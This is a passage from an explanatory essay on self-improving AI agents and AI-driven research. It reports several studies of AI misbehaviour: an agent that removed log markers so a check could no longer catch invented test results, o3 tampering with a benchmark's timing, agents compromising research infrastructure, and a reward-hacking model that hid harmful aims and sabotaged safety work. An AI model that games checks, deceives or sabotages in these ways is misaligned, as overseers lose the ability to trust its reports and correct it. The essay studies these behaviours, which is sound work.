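In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up results from tools it had not used, including reports that all the tests had passed. The researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating one. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using their tools.

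One agent scored 1.67 after its lineage had tried several real remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, although the model still invented results. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, the agent had removed them, so the check could no longer detect the invented results.

The researchers call this objective hacking and compare it to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. It is less clear whether the agent meant to cheat, though the outer program would have given it a perfect score either way. A comment in its new code describes a change to a more structured log format, so it may have been tidying up carelessly. But the researchers also found that objective hacking was more common when agents could see the code that checked them, which suggests that some agents used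 what they knew about the scoring.

Schmidhuber's original machine was meant to be safe from this kind of mistake. *Goedel Machines* explains that it could replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement was useful according to the current one. The Darwin system had no such protection, because the score depended on a log that the agents' own code produced. A hospital program that kept the records used to judge it would have the same weakness.

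### Whether a better coder is a better improver

The Darwin system relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding problems will also be better at rewriting itself. There is some reason to doubt this, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in 2025). Using completed runs, they compared each agent's score, which guided the search, with the best result any of its descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation for the Darwin system's score was 0.285 when agents with more tests counted for more, and 0.406 when all agents counted equally. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.444. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, so a high score predicts better descendants only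 weakly.

Their alternative judges an agent by its whole family:

family score(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 10 of 30. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A is the better coder, but B looks like the more promising parent because its family has passed 22 of 40 tests (55%), while A's has passed 16 of 40 (40%). The system draws a random estimate for each family, with more variation where there have been few tests, and picks the family with the highest estimate. A family with few tests can therefore be picked, and tested further, even when another family has a higher score.

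The system also decides whether to create a new agent or retest an existing one. It creates a new agent if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents, so most of the effort goes into finding out which agents are good.

The family score had a correlation of 0.778 with later success when agents with more tests counted for more, and 0.512 when all agents counted equally. The score has an advantage because it uses the results of descendants that the system has already tested. Wang and colleagues left out the results most closely tied to the outcome they were predicting, but the score is still little help in predicting how an agent's descendants will do before the agent has any.

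All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 problems. The new system reached 56.7%, the Darwin system 53.3% and SICA 50%. The new system solved only two more problems than the Darwin system, but its advantage in computing time was more impressive. It used 517 hours of allocated processor time, compared with the Darwin system's 1,231. In a larger run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

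Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how good each agent's descendants will become could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. The proof makes generous assumptions: only the final agent counts, tests can be repeated without side effects, every rewrite uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine ran only once, and its search used up its own resources. A hospital program couldn't repeat the same morning on the ward with a different version of itself, and a bad version could do harm before anyone chose the final one.

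These results support part of Kruel's case, since a system that measures only how well its agents do a task may choose poor ancestors. But the ability to improve still doesn't have to be a terminal goal. Wang and colleagues define the objective of the whole search as

J = E[U(final agent)]

where U is the share of coding problems the agent solves. An agent's potential for improvement counts only because it may lead to a final agent that solves more problems. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, the value of every improvement ultimately depends on tasks that people chose.

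### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin system, people wrote the instructions for finding a new feature by hand, and agents couldn't change them. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes those instructions editable too. It distinguishes a task agent, which solves the problems, from a meta agent, which modifies existing agents and creates new ones, and the system can rewrite both. The aim is to get improvement on tasks other than coding, such as scheduling hospital beds, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code.

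Other designs change how agents learn from each other. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) guides changes through what it calls comparative evolution. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method called Group-Evolving Agents, whose fifth-best agent scored 58.3%, while the Darwin system's best scored 56.7%. The lead is small, but it suggests that an improvement found in one line of agents can be useful in another.

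The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a system somewhat closer to Omohundro's picture. Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools for itself while working on a software problem, rather than in a separate period of improvement, and the tools are a means to solving that problem. But its designers built it to do this, so it shows that an agent can improve itself to complete a task, not that an agent will do so unprompted.

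### AI research inside the laboratories

Companies now use AI for much of the work of making better AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

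People still supply the goals. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude is improving AI in a small way, but it does so because somebody gave it that task and a way to measure success.

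Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

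The evidence about whether Claude can choose research directions is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model five months earlier was 51%. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

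In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed and runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Claude reached level 4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it would identify the problem itself, then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic hasn't recorded level 5 in any area it measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledged that researchers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries a risk.

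OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation uses 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human effort. High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

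These are the companies' own figures. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers. Experts also disagree about what the trend means. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the Georgetown research centre's July 2025 workshop, records that some observers expect fully automated research, while others see the trend as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

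If people remain responsible for choosing goals, their share of the work will limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that choosing problems and judging results take a tenth of the time, and AI does everything else 52 times faster. The total speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/52) ≈ 8.5

If people still choose the goals and that takes a tenth of research time, research would go only 10 times faster even if the rest took no time. A company that thinks a system can choose goals well therefore has a reason to hand over that choice too, whether or not the system wants to take over.

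### Improvement without a self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI could speed up its own development without any system having improvement as its own goal. AI development consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running training and testing the results. Developers could automate these tasks one after another with systems that each do a limited job. Progress would accelerate as better tools helped build still better ones. Drexler argued that people were therefore wrong to picture advanced AI as one agent that rewrites itself.

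If Drexler is right, it is slightly misleading to ask what goal a self-improving AI needs, because the process that improves itself is a company with its staff, models and computers. The people who run the company want improvement for commercial, scientific or other reasons, and their choices can keep development going even when one project is restricted. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model as a safety measure, and the computing power allocated to the Astra experiments it tracked fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocations to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI's explanation is that researchers found other uses for the computers, which does not require any model to have had the goal of gaining capacity.

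As in Drexler's picture, people at the laboratories assign tasks and decide what to do with the results. But the laboratories use general models that can plan, write code, run experiments and direct other agents, rather than the many narrow systems he describes. A limited task also doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. OpenAI reports that in July it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, adds that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face. Agents can evidently cause trouble while working on a task someone else gave them, whether or not they have long-term ambitions.

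If models also take over the choice of goals, Anthropic thinks they might be aligned and capable enough to solve safety problems that people haven't, or wise enough to stop. It also thinks the rare faults in present models could grow as each model builds the next. An agent faces the same problem when it can't be sure its successor will share its goal, except that here the first model's goal may already be slightly wrong.

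### Knowing what the user wanted

Kruel asked when software would become superhumanly good at understanding people and yet worse than its predecessors at doing what they mean. METR's 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes a milder form of the combination he doubted. In METR's tests, several models tried to get high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or the task setup. When asked to make a program faster in one task, OpenAI's o3 interfered with how the test measured time.

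After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its behavior matched what the user intended, and it answered no in ten out of ten attempts. Instructions not to cheat made little difference on a task where METR tried them. The model could therefore identify what the user intended, at least when asked, but this ability didn't prevent it from cheating.

METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found more cheating when they stopped hiding their checks.

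The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a capable system will aim to get human intentions right unless somebody makes an exception. It is weaker evidence about which goals o3 does have. A high score might be a terminal goal for the model. Training might instead have taught it to do whatever raises a visible score, without making the score a goal, as the post on self-improvement-executors would predict. The model might also have interpreted the task as a contest in which any method was allowed, and judged its conduct differently when METR asked a different question. Its later answer doesn't show what it was representing when it acted. Testing the model on a task whose score it has reason to think nobody will record or use could help separate these explanations.

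Cheating also makes it harder to say how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and about 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Eight hours is beyond the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two scoring rules. The evaluator has to decide what counts as correct before they can say how capable the model is.

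### Wrong answers and bad conduct

Some other experiments give more support to the idea that being right and behaving well go together. For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The training included nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's.

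Follow-up studies also produced misalignment without bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers got similar effects by training models on incorrect answers in several subjects. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona" and that helped control the effect.

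If training a model to give wrong answers about medicine also makes it hostile to people, then correctness and good conduct must be connected inside the model. This seems to support the 2013 commenter who thought that a general concern for getting things right would include getting intentions right. Bensinger's argument gives no reason to expect such a connection. The connection presumably comes from human writing, in which people who knowingly give harmful advice tend to be malicious in other ways too.

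But a control experiment by Betley and co-authors suggests that the connection isn't with accuracy as such. They kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was just as flawed, but providing it was now helpful. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's character, and a model might equally learn that its character is honest only in some situations. In another version of the experiment, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

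Betley and co-authors didn't claim to fully explain the effect. It varied between models, and answers to a few short questions may not predict how a model would act when it could do serious harm. The researchers also tested the reverse of the commenter's proposal. They trained models to be wrong, and the models' conduct got worse. This doesn't show that training a model to be right would make it behave well. Developers who reward correct answers also usually have to measure correctness with a score, which a model can sometimes raise by cheating.

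The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether an agent would protect its terminal goal, because the model had no control over its own training. The model had also received extensive training in good conduct before the researchers made it misaligned, so the new examples may only have restored what it had already learned.

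### When cheating spreads

In the experiments on wrong answers, researchers used data they had deliberately made bad. Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* tested whether something similar could happen through ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

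The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time other kinds of misconduct increased, though nobody had rewarded them. When the researchers asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about harmful aims while giving a reassuring answer. It was willing to cooperate with people with malicious purposes. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases, in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect.

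After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in training but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. A hospital that judged its program by how politely it answered nurses might therefore learn little about how it ordered drugs overnight.

The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As with the computer security class, the same act had different effects depending on how the model could interpret it. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that defies people, and having permission gives it less reason to draw that conclusion.

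MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating more likely by giving the model knowledge of how to cheat and choosing tasks that were vulnerable to it, so the rates they found don't describe the models Anthropic releases. Their study also can't show whether the model had acquired a new terminal goal or a collection of habits that go together. The difference would matter most in unfamiliar situations, where habits might not carry over but an agent with a lasting goal would look for another way to reach it.
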